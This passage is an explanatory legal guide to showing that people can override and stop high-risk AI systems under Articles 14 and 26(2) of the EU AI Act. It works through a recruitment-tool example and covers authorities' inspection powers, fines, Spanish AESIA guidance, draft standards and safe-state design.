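# Demonstrating that a human can override a high-risk AI system under Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act

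## What Articles 14 and 26(2) require, and of whom

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. For the systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system while it runs, override its outputs and stop it. Article 14 covers the design and supply of these systems, and Article 26(2) the choice of people to oversee them.

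Suppose an employer buys a recruitment tool that scores job applications and emails a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. After a software update on a Friday, the tool starts to misread foreign degree certificates, and by Monday it has rejected 300 qualified applicants. One of them complains. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act, writes to ask the employer whether a person could have stopped the rejections, and how the employer knows. The employer can point to a pause button in the software and a recruiter's name on an organisation chart. At best, these answer the first question. Nobody pressed the button, and the chart doesn't show whether the recruiter could have.

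### Which systems, which organisations

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires an outside check under EU product law, such as a lift or a medical device. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which ranges from credit scoring to border control. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows recruitment at point 4(a) of that annex, including systems "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

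Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal data almost certainly does. Involving a recruiter would not exempt the tool either, because the European Commission took the view in draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement in a system's decisions does not affect whether it is high-risk (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

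The Act then assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. Here the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. An employer that does this with a general-purpose model has the duties of both provider and deployer, so it is responsible if the agent lacks a stop function.

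### What Article 14 demands of the system

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, changed many parts of the Act but not Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026.

Article 14(1) obliges the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that natural persons can oversee it "effectively" for as long as it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the manual for a recruitment system tells recruiters to read each rejection before it goes out, and recruiters under time pressure approve rejections without reading them, the vendor can hardly call their behaviour unforeseeable.

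Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build a measure into the system where technically feasible (point (a)) or identify one for the deployer to carry out (point (b)).

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer, the person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight, must be in a position to do. Its first three points concern understanding:

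- (a) know the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly.

In the recruitment case, a recruiter who meets these conditions knows that the tool is weak on foreign certificates, notices that rejections have doubled since Friday, and can tell what a low score does and does not mean. To reverse or stop the rejections, the recruiter also needs the powers in points (d) and (e). Point (d) is the power to override the system, either by deciding not to use it in a particular situation or by disregarding, replacing or reversing an output, as when the recruiter puts a rejected candidate back on the list. Point (e) is the power to intervene in the system's operation or to stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings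 it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, but a workable definition is a condition in which the halted system creates no new harm and someone can account for its unfinished actions, which here would include rejections already in the outgoing mail queue.

An overseer can have either understanding or power without the other. A recruiter with a read-only account may see exactly what is going wrong but be unable to change it, while a colleague with full permissions may never look. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which analysed the text before its final adoption, reads points (d) and (e) as requiring "causal power" over the system and "self-control", roughly the capacity to make one's own decision and act on it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, states that Article 14 does not demand a human presence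 but "requires that a human be able to override". That is a fair account of (d), but it omits the power to stop the system in (e) and the understanding that would give an overseer reason to use either power.

The recitals, the explanatory statements at the head of the Act, help to interpret its articles but create no duties. *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes somewhat beyond Article 14. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. It should also include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". In the recruitment case, the most useful such mechanism would be an alert on an abnormal rejection rate.

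### Where the provider's duty ends and the deployer's begins

Article 14 binds the provider. Even paragraph 4 governs the condition in which the provider supplies the system, although it reads like a list of the overseer's duties. The Austrian regulator RTR makes the same distinction in *Deployer obligations*, which states that providers implement the basic oversight tools and deployers then assign the people.

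The deployer's duties come from Article 26, which the Omnibus also left unchanged and which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces. Paragraph 1 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions for use that the provider must supply. Under Article 13(3)(d), those instructions must describe the human oversight measures, so Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to carry out the measures that Article 14(3)(b) leaves to it. If the instructions call for a trained recruiter to review rejections before they are sent, an employer that switches on automatic rejection emails has breached Article 26(1).

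Paragraph 2 adds a duty that does not depend on what the provider wrote. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for the task, as well as "the necessary support". The Act does not define support, but it could plausibly include time, staffing and management backing. Recital 91, in the version on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91* page, treats an adequate level of AI literacy as part of competence. The Omnibus softened the Act's general literacy rule in Article 4, so organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26(2) kept its wording, however, so an employer cannot use the softer rule to excuse an overseer who does not understand the tool.

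Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. The employer may therefore decide who reviews rejections, on which shifts and with what internal procedure, but it must have someone review them.

If a product has no way to hold the queue, the vendor is in breach of Article 14. The employer also has a problem under Article 26(2), because authority to intervene is of little use without a control to exercise it. A deployer therefore has good reason to try the controls before it signs the contract.

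### No test in the text, and the case for one

Articles 14 and 26 do not mention a demonstration, a drill or a test of the overseer. They also set no response time or minimum rate for catching errors.

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it reaches the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and to ensure that it complies with Article 14 and the other requirements in the same section. Their technical documentation must demonstrate that compliance and include an assessment of the oversight measures. They must also demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. The provider ought therefore to hold some evidence that the pause button works, though the Act prescribes no method for producing it.

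Deployers have no equivalent duty. They must cooperate with authorities under Article 26(12), which may involve answering hard questions. Article 27 also requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to describe how they implement human oversight when they assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. It does not cover ordinary private employers, and a description would not show that the oversight works.

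Neither article makes the lack of a drill an infringement in itself. A deployer could argue that appointing a trained and authorised person is enough, because the legislators wrote testing duties where they wanted them and seem to have left them out of Article 26 deliberately. But the deployer must still show that the person is competent and authorised, and the wording of the duties makes that hard to do with documents alone.

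"Effectively overseen" describes a result. If recruiters who follow the instructions cannot notice a fault and halt the tool before the rejections go out, the oversight is ineffective, whatever buttons the interface contains. Only observation can establish whether they can. The word "enabled" in Article 14(4) likewise concerns what people can actually do with the system. Article 26(2) refers to persons "who have" the necessary authority. An employer may write that authority into a job description, but recruiters do not have it if the software reserves the pause function for administrators, or if custom requires sign-off from a manager who does not work weekends. Trying to pause the tool on a Saturday would expose either problem.

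Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. An employer that has never worked out how to halt the system would struggle to comply.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies every ability in Article 14(4), so no single standard applies to all systems. If a tool only drafts a shortlist that a recruiter will read next week, the power to hold the batch may be enough to meet the stop requirement in point (e), and a rehearsed emergency halt would be excessive. A tool that emails rejections at night with nobody watching needs stronger measures, because what is proportionate depends on the system's autonomy and potential harm. The phrase appears only in Article 14. Article 26(2) uses just the word "necessary", which still ties the overseer's authority to the task but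 gives the deployer less room to argue for limiting it.

A checklist is the obvious alternative to a demonstration and takes less work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers sample items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether a stop button exists, and warns that such lists may fall short of the Act's aim of mitigating risk. The employer in the recruitment case could truthfully tick both items. A demonstration is therefore best understood as a means of proving compliance that the Act's wording supports but does not require.

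The Commission may yet narrow the gap, since the Omnibus requires it to issue guidelines on Article 26. The May 2026 draft guidelines dealt only with classification and left compliance obligations for later, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

### When the duties start to apply

As of December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. For Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. Recital 40 of the amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance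 and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

Articles 14 and 26 do not directly apply to machinery, because the Omnibus moved it to a different part of Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) nevertheless lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Recital 42 names the design requirements, including Article 14, as the model for those acts, but it does not name Article 26.

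Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption covers Article 26(2) as well as Article 14. According to Recital 39, the date of the first unit of a given type and model applies to all later units. If the vendor first sold its recruitment tool in the EU in early 2027 and never significantly changes the design, neither article applies to an employer that buys a copy in 2029.

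Few employers should count on this exemption. The Act's definitions in Article 3 do not cover a significant change in design. The nearest defined term is "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recruitment software changes often, and a deployer that relies on the exemption will need a version history from its vendor to support its claim.

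Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 "in any case", that is, even if the design never changes. This deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so it is better read as covering only those systems, although the law firm Cooley presents it as a general extension for the public sector. On that reading, a city that already uses a recruitment tool when the rules start to apply has until 2030, while a city that adopts a newly launched one in 2028 must have its overseers in place from the first day of use.

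## What authorities can demand and what official guidance asks for

The employer whose recruitment tool rejected 300 qualified applicants can answer the authority's letter in writing. It is less clear whether the employer must also let an inspector watch a recruiter stop the tool, because no EU provision mentions such a demonstration. The answer depends on how the deployer's duty to cooperate in Article 26(12) interacts with the AI Act's enforcement chapter and an older regulation on product inspections.

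### How product-inspection powers reach a deployer

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs how national authorities check goods on the EU market, such as toys and electrical equipment. Its Article 14(4) (consolidated text, European Union, 2024) lists the powers that every member state must give those authorities over "economic operators", which normally means manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain.

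Article 74(1) of the AI Act widens the range of operators and products that authorities can inspect. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, "economic operator" includes every operator listed in Article 2(1), deployers among them, and "product" includes every AI system the Act covers. Authorities can therefore inspect an employer that uses such a system much as they can inspect a toy importer, even if the employer has never sold software.

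The list is a minimum, so national law may add to it. A member state may also choose whether the authority uses a power directly, works through another public body or applies to a court first. An employer could therefore receive the same demand as a letter in one country and a court order in another.

Article 14(4)(f) lets an authority open an investigation on its own initiative, without waiting for a complaint. Article 26(5), as given on the European Commission's page, also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so 300 rejections found to be discriminatory could well qualify.

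These powers have applied to AI systems since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An authority cannot find a breach of Article 26 until that article applies, which is in December 2027 for a recruitment tool.

### Documents, visits and technical tests

An authority's request for documents has the firmest legal basis. Article 14(4)(a) of the 2019 regulation covers relevant documents, data and "information on compliance", in any format and wherever the operator stores them. The employer would have to hand over the recruiter's appointment, training records, the internal procedure for pausing the tool, the logs it controls and the results of any drill. The authority may use anything it finds as evidence, such as an email from the recruiter complaining that the pause button is greyed out. Under Article 78(2) of the AI Act, the authority may request only data strictly necessary for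 its task.

It is less clear whether an authority can demand a document that does not exist yet. The phrase "information on compliance" is probably broad enough for an authority to require the employer to explain in writing how a recruiter would stop the tool on a Saturday. It is a stretch to read it as allowing the authority to order the employer to run a drill and report the result.

Point (d) allows the authority to make unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products, and point (e) allows it to enter business premises to identify non-compliance and obtain evidence. Under Article 74(5) of the AI Act, it may also carry out the inspections in point (d) remotely. For a cloud-based recruitment tool, that might mean a video call in which a recruiter shares a screen.

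Authorities could base a technical test on several provisions, most of which concern the product more than the people who use it. Under point (j), an authority may acquire samples, even under a cover identity, and inspect or reverse-engineer them. For example, it could subscribe to the recruitment tool under another name, enter invented applicants and press pause. Article 74(5) lets authorities use this power remotely too. Such a test would show whether the vendor's product can stop, but it would miss a fault in the employer's own set-up, such as a permission setting that reserves the pause function for administrators.

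Article 74(12) obliges only providers to give authorities full access to documentation and development data. Article 74(13) gives authorities access to source code only if they need it to assess the system against the Act's design requirements and have already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request a test under Article 77. Suppose a national equality body suspects that the tool discriminates against people who trained abroad. Under the amended article, it requests documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the vendor or the employer where necessary. According to Recital 36 of the Omnibus, the equality body also keeps any power it has under other laws to approach the employer directly. If the documents are not enough to determine whether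 an infringement occurred, the equality body may ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing of the system "through technical means". The authority must then organise the testing within a reasonable time.

This is the AI Act's most explicit basis for testing a high-risk system already in use. But its purpose is to find infringements of fundamental rights law, so a test could show that the tool misreads foreign certificates without testing the pause button.

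### Can an authority insist on a live override?

The best argument for such a power combines the authorities' power to inspect with the deployer's duty to cooperate. Article 26(12) obliges deployers to cooperate "in any action" that authorities take in relation to the system to implement the Act, and an inspection is such an action. If an inspector on a lawful visit asks a recruiter to put a rejected candidate back on the list, the employer's refusal itself seems to breach Article 26.

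That argument is stronger when the authority is acting under Article 79. If an authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system against "all the requirements and obligations" in the Act, and operators must cooperate "as necessary". Those obligations include Article 26(2), so the evaluation covers the recruiter's competence and authority. Watching the recruiter try to stop the tool is an obvious way to evaluate both, although an interview and a look at the account permissions might be enough.

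The employer could reply that a duty to cooperate with an authority's actions does not expand the authority's powers. Point (d) allows physical checks "of products", which do not include recruiters. The Omnibus gives this reply some support. Its new Article 75a(6) lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, order operators to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, "in addition to" the powers in the 2019 regulation. If those powers already included such orders, the new provision would seem unnecessary. But Recital 33 of the Omnibus describes the AI Office's new provisions as both specifying and complementing the general powers, so Article 75a(6) may partly spell out powers that authorities already had.

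An authority can probably require a deployer to show during an inspection how its override and stop controls work. Its power to order a staged exercise, with a named recruiter and a deliberately introduced fault, is less certain. National law may grant that power expressly, and courts have not had a chance to rule on it because Article 26 does not apply yet.

Any such demand must also be proportionate under Article 14(2) of the 2019 regulation. Halting the tool in live use could delay the applications of people unconnected to the complaint. An authority could check most of the same things on a test copy filled with invented applicants, with little disruption to anyone, and an employer that already has such a copy can offer it.

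Good drill records may make an authority less likely to ask for a live drill. Under Article 74(13), on source code, and Article 77(3), on technical testing, authorities must use documents before more intrusive methods. Neither provision governs a deployer's override, but an authority that followed the same order would read the deployer's drill records before asking to see a drill. Convincing records might satisfy it, but an organisation chart that only names someone would give it a reason to inspect in person.

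### Which authority is in charge

The AI Act divides supervision by sector, so the sender of the letter depends on who uses the system and for what.

| Use of the system | Authority | Basis in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by an ordinary employer | The market surveillance authority that the member state designates | Article 70 |
| A medical device, lift or other product under Section A of Annex I | The existing authority for that product, unless the member state appoints another | Article 74(3) |
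| Financial services by a regulated bank or insurer | The national financial supervisor, unless the member state appoints another | Article 74(6) and (7) |
| Law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions | Article 74(8) |
| Use by EU institutions and agencies | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |
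| A company's use of a system that it built on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions | Article 75(1) |

A single organisation can fall under more than one of these authorities. The financial supervisor is responsible only where the system's use is directly connected with financial services, so it would examine a bank's credit-scoring system but probably not the tool the bank uses to recruit cashiers. The rule for police also depends on how the system is used, so the ordinary authority would normally supervise a police force's system for screening job applicants. Supervision of courts must not interfere with judicial independence, and the European Data Protection Supervisor has no authority over the Court of Justice acting in its judicial capacity.

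A vendor and its customer can also have different supervisors. If a vendor sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the vendor, but national authorities still supervise an employer outside the vendor's corporate group. A national authority that suspects the vendor's stop function is defective can ask the AI Office to assess it. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, but the employer may have to correct its own arrangements much sooner.

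### Orders and fines

An authority that finds a breach can order the deployer to end it under Article 14(4)(g) of the 2019 regulation. For the employer, that might mean giving weekend recruiters the right to pause the tool. After an evaluation under Article 79, the authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for the correction. It must state its exact grounds and normally give the operator at least 10 working days to be heard before it issues the order. An employer given the minimum 10 days to be heard and the maximum 15 to correct the breach has 25 working days, which is little time to recruit and train an overseer.

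If the operator does not take adequate action, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Recall under the AI Act includes "disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The authority may therefore stop the use of a tool if the employer cannot show that it is able to stop it. Member states may also let authorities reclaim the costs of their work on a breach, including testing.

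Under Article 99(4), deployers can be fined for breaching their obligations under Article 26. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary based on the consolidated text, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request has a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1%. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized businesses. For an employer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fines are €30 million and €10 million. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

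Because an employer can be penalised for giving misleading information, it is safer to test who can pause the tool before answering the letter than to rely on the organisation chart. If the employer writes that a recruiter can pause the tool at any hour, and the inspector finds that only administrators can, the employer has to account for the misleading answer as well as the recruiter's inability to pause the tool.

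These fines are maximums. Under Article 99(7), authorities are to consider, among other things, the technical and organisational measures the operator had in place and how far it cooperated. Drill records could therefore help even a deployer whose override failed when it was needed, if they show that the deployer looked for faults and fixed them.

### What Spain's supervisor asks deployers to document

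The most detailed official guidance considered here is a guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI. It grew out of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with help from technical advisers and prospective regulators. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA presents it as a temporary measure until harmonised standards are available. The December 2025 edition predates the Omnibus, but its advice on oversight is largely unaffected because the Omnibus did not change Articles 14 or 26(2).

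AESIA goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and divides the measures between provider and deployer. The provider supplies the technical means, such as the interface and the stop mechanism. The deployer identifies what the Act requires of the business process the system will support, and must "guarantee through acceptance tests" that the system meets those requirements. Once the system is in use, the deployer is responsible for keeping its behaviour in line with the Act.

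An acceptance test is a check that a buyer runs before putting a system into use. The employer could load the recruitment tool with invented candidates, reject one, restore that candidate to the list, then pause the queue and confirm that the system sends no emails. AESIA's guide does not prescribe a method or a pass mark, but it goes further than Article 26, which does not mention acceptance tests. A Spanish deployer that skips them would be ignoring its own supervisor's published advice, while an authority elsewhere could treat the guide as just a sensible example.

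For the period of use, AESIA expects a governance model, which means a written account of who oversees the system and how. It should cover:

- an organisational structure that brings together business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors;
- procedures for supervising the system from design through to daily use;
- regular assessments of risk and impact;
- training for everyone who interacts with the system, with an evaluation of whether they have absorbed it.

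The provider supplies governance guides and the deployer adapts them to its organisation. AESIA's example of an insulin pump shows the intended level of detail. It covers the handling of alerts and a doctor's validation of each proposed dose, and the hospital pays special attention to training and evaluation when a new version arrives. In the recruitment case, someone following the same practice would have checked the tool after Friday's update.

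AESIA also asks for a means of deactivating the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and a business continuity plan that allows the underlying process to recover. This is sound advice for employers too, because a recruiter who knows that pausing the tool will leave 2,000 applications with nobody to read them has a strong reason not to pause it.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents. Twenty are for the provider and eleven for the deployer, and they share one on biometric identification. Eight of the deployer's eleven set out what it requires of the system on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The other three bear directly on oversight:

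- the governance model that the deployer applies while the system is in use;
- the level of autonomy that the system has in the deployer's use case;
- the governance procedure that goes with that level.

The eight requirement documents suit a system that a deployer commissions better than one it buys off the shelf. An employer that subscribes to a standard recruitment tool does not write a specification, but it could turn the documents' headings into questions for the vendor before signing.

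A more serious weakness is that the list contains almost no results. It includes the provider's manual for interrupting the system but no record that anyone at the deployer has interrupted it. It also omits the acceptance tests and training evaluations that AESIA recommends elsewhere in the guide, as well as overseers' responses to deliberately wrong outputs, which AESIA suggests analysing. An employer could complete its share of the list with descriptions alone and still not know whether the pause button works. Adding the test results would make the list a reasonable starting point for an evidence file, which is the documents, test results and logs that support a deployer's claim.

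### A draft standard written for providers

AESIA pointed readers to prEN 18229-1, a European standard then in preparation that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

DIN, the German standards body, published the English text of that draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to its abstract, the draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. DIN's project page describes it as "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the AI Act's terms, these are mainly providers.

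The table of contents, also published by DIN, follows Article 14 closely. Separate clauses set functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for the transition to a safe state. Others cover the time available to react, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overloaded overseers. One clause covers testing for automation bias, but no clause title mentions verifying the override or stop functions, although the functional requirements could include their own test criteria.

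One group of clauses in the standard covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including the conditions for doing so, the documentation and limits on the remaining risk. The standard could therefore affect deployers indirectly. A provider that applies it will write such measures into its instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow. If the instructions call for a monthly test of the pause function, the deployer is legally required to run it.

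Following the standard mainly benefits the provider legally. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that conforms to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Article 14, but not to the deployer's duties in Section 3. A vendor could use a cited standard to support its claim that the tool has an adequate stop function. The employer could use the vendor's conformity as evidence that it bought a suitable tool, but it would still have to show that its recruiter has the competence and authority to use the stop function.

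Even for the provider, the presumption is not conclusive. Under Article 79(6), an authority may trace a system's non-compliance to shortcomings in the standard itself.

A draft standard gives no presumption of conformity. The route to a final text may be shorter than usual, because in October 2025 the European standards bodies agreed to let the delayed AI standards be published directly after a positive enquiry vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that this would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The Commission would still have to cite the final standard in the Official Journal. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), may be useful as general advice, but it would have to be adopted as a European standard and cited before it could give a presumption under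 the Act.

### What the Commission has supplied, and what is missing

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only classification. Recital 40 of the Omnibus calls for support on the high-risk requirements and the deployer's obligations "in due time" but sets no date. Guidelines for AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027, but their stated subject is how the AI Act fits with existing product law. Anything the Commission publishes on Article 26 will be advisory, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

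On 16 November 2026, the Commission released a draft questionnaire for deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which requires the deployer to describe its human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

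Once the template is final, these deployers must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. They must also update their answers when the facts change. If a city council with a recruitment tool writes that a trained officer reviews every rejection, the authority will have that statement on file before any complaint arrives and can compare it with what an inspector finds.

The council's questionnaire will then be compulsory, just as the Act's duties, the authorities' powers and the fines are binding on every deployer they cover. AESIA's guide, the draft standards and the Commission's guidelines are advisory, although an authority may well use them to judge what a careful deployer would have done. Like the Act, AESIA's guide sets no procedure for demonstrating a stop, no pass mark, no interval for repeating the exercise and no response time. The draft standard does have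 a clause on the "reaction timeframe". A deployer has to start there, because a stop that takes an hour is useless if the rejection emails go out within a minute.

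## The kinds of override and the time each one needs

How quickly a person must act depends on what they are trying to do. Putting one rejected candidate back on the list requires a different control from halting the whole recruitment tool. Article 14(4), as the European Commission reproduces it, covers the power to override in point (d) and the power to intervene or stop in point (e).

A deployer testing these powers should test five actions separately: not using the system for a case, disregarding an output, replacing an output, reversing an output that has already taken effect, and stopping the system. A tool can support some of these but not others. The Act does not list the software features each action needs, but most of them follow from what the person has to achieve.

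### Five acts and the controls behind them

A recruiter may decide not to use the tool for one applicant, perhaps because it handles certificates from the applicant's country badly. The software must then accept an application with no score and carry it through to the interview stage. If the score is a mandatory field, the recruiter has to run the tool anyway and try to disregard the result. It also becomes harder to go without the tool if the employer has let go everyone who used to read applications by hand.

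A person can disregard an output only if there is a hold before it takes effect. A score that a recruiter reads has no effect until the recruiter acts on it, but a score that triggers a rejection email needs a hold built by the vendor. That hold can fail if the tool sends each rejection after 24 hours unless someone objects, because every rejection will go out when the recruiter is off sick. A disregarded score can also do harm later if it stays on file and a colleague uses it to sort the candidates.

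To replace an output, the recruiter needs an editable decision field that every later step reads. Sometimes the edit changes only what the screen shows, while the mailing module keeps using the original score. A nightly re-scoring run may also overwrite the edit. If accepting a rejection takes one click and changing it takes a form with a written reason, recruiters will probably change fewer than they should. AESIA expects the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the one the responsible person finally took. Comparing the two entries with the email the candidate received would show whether the replacement took effect.

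Reversal needs a rollback path, which is a way to find and undo everything the output caused. The employer can easily restore the candidate's status in the database, but by then she has read the email and may have accepted another job. The employer can also send a correction and reopen the shortlist, though the vacancy is gone once someone else has signed the contract.

A stop must halt queued and ongoing work as well as new work. If the pause button halts the scoring but not the outgoing mail, 80 waiting rejections still go out after the recruiter presses it. Other stops fail because a scheduled job restarts the tool at midnight or a second copy is running at another office. Point (e) also allows an intervention short of a full stop. The recruiter could switch the tool to manual sending, which holds back the rejections while the scoring continues.

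### When stopping is dangerous

Article 14(4)(e) calls for a halt "in a safe state". If a recruiter halts a tool that ranks applications, the applications wait until someone reads them, and nobody is harmed. But a patient who relies on an insulin pump can become seriously ill within hours if it stops delivering. The safe state may be the last dosing schedule the doctor approved, with an alarm to summon help. If the fault is that the pump delivers too much insulin, however, delivery has to stop. The hospital must therefore decide the safe state for each kind of fault in advance, because whoever presses the button will have no time to work it out.

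The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, a recruitment tool that has stopped is arguably still in an unsafe state until someone knows how many rejections it sent.

Actions cut off halfway create this kind of uncertainty. If the stop falls between marking a candidate as rejected and emailing her, the database lists her as rejected but she has not been told. The specification defines an atomic operation as one that the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If the vendor builds the two steps as one atomic operation, the stop can fall only before both or after both.

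### Handing control to a person

A person needs control of a system before they can stop it. ISO/IEC calls the handover a transfer of control. One controller releases a set of control points, such as switches or software functions, and another takes them over. The transfer alone does not apply control. A recruiter who logs in on Saturday with borrowed administrator rights has taken over the pause function, but the tool keeps sending emails until she uses it. Taking over control and applying it both take time, and an employer that counts only the time to apply it will overestimate how quickly it can stop the tool.

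The specification sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show the controller its state well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A recruitment tool fails the first condition if the screen shows "paused" while the queue is still emptying, and the second if the connection drops and the pause command never arrives. ISO/IEC calls this second failure an "out of control state" and lists interrupted communication and limited resources among its causes. A stop command that runs through the same server as the tool can therefore fail when that server is overloaded, which may be when the recruiter needs it.

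Under the specification, a transfer of control ideally stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and causes minimal interruption. The specification also covers how to verify and validate controllability and includes sample documentation for the results, so an employer could ask its vendor for test reports in that form. Such reports have limited legal weight because the specification is not a harmonised standard. Its "controller" can be an external agent other than a human, so a tool that only a monitoring program can halt might meet the definition but would not satisfy Article 14, which gives that power to natural persons.

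### When the Act requires a suspension or a second check

An overseer normally decides when to intervene, but Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend a risky system. In the European Commission's text, the deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay".

Suspension is a larger step than a stop. A recruiter can stop the tool and restart it an hour later. To suspend it, the employer has to take it out of use at every office until it has dealt with the risk, which may take weeks, and have people read the applications meanwhile. The employer therefore needs a manager with authority over all the offices as well as a recruiter with a pause button. The phrase "without undue delay" applies to the duty to inform, and the paragraph sets no separate deadline for suspending, but it would still be hard to defend an employer that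 left the tool running while it drafted the letters.

Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following the governance rules in financial services law. That concession mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend still appears to apply.

Article 26(10) requires a narrower stop. Police who use a biometric system to search recorded material for a particular suspect must, in most cases, request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop the use linked to that request "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data from that use. A force whose software can only be stopped as a whole would have to interrupt its other investigations too.

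Remote biometric identification systems identify people by matching them against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a casino lawfully uses cameras to spot people on its exclusion list, two employees must each confirm a match before a guard turns the visitor away. If the second employee sees the first one's answer before looking at the images, the two checks are hardly separate. The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

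### Approving decisions and overseeing them

Two-person verification makes human approval a condition of every decision. AESIA recommends something similar, with one person instead of two, for most high-risk uses. Its guide describes three roles for people:

- *Human-in-command* means that a person is ultimately responsible for the system and takes the critical decisions about it, such as whether to use it at all. AESIA wants this in every case.
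- *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect.
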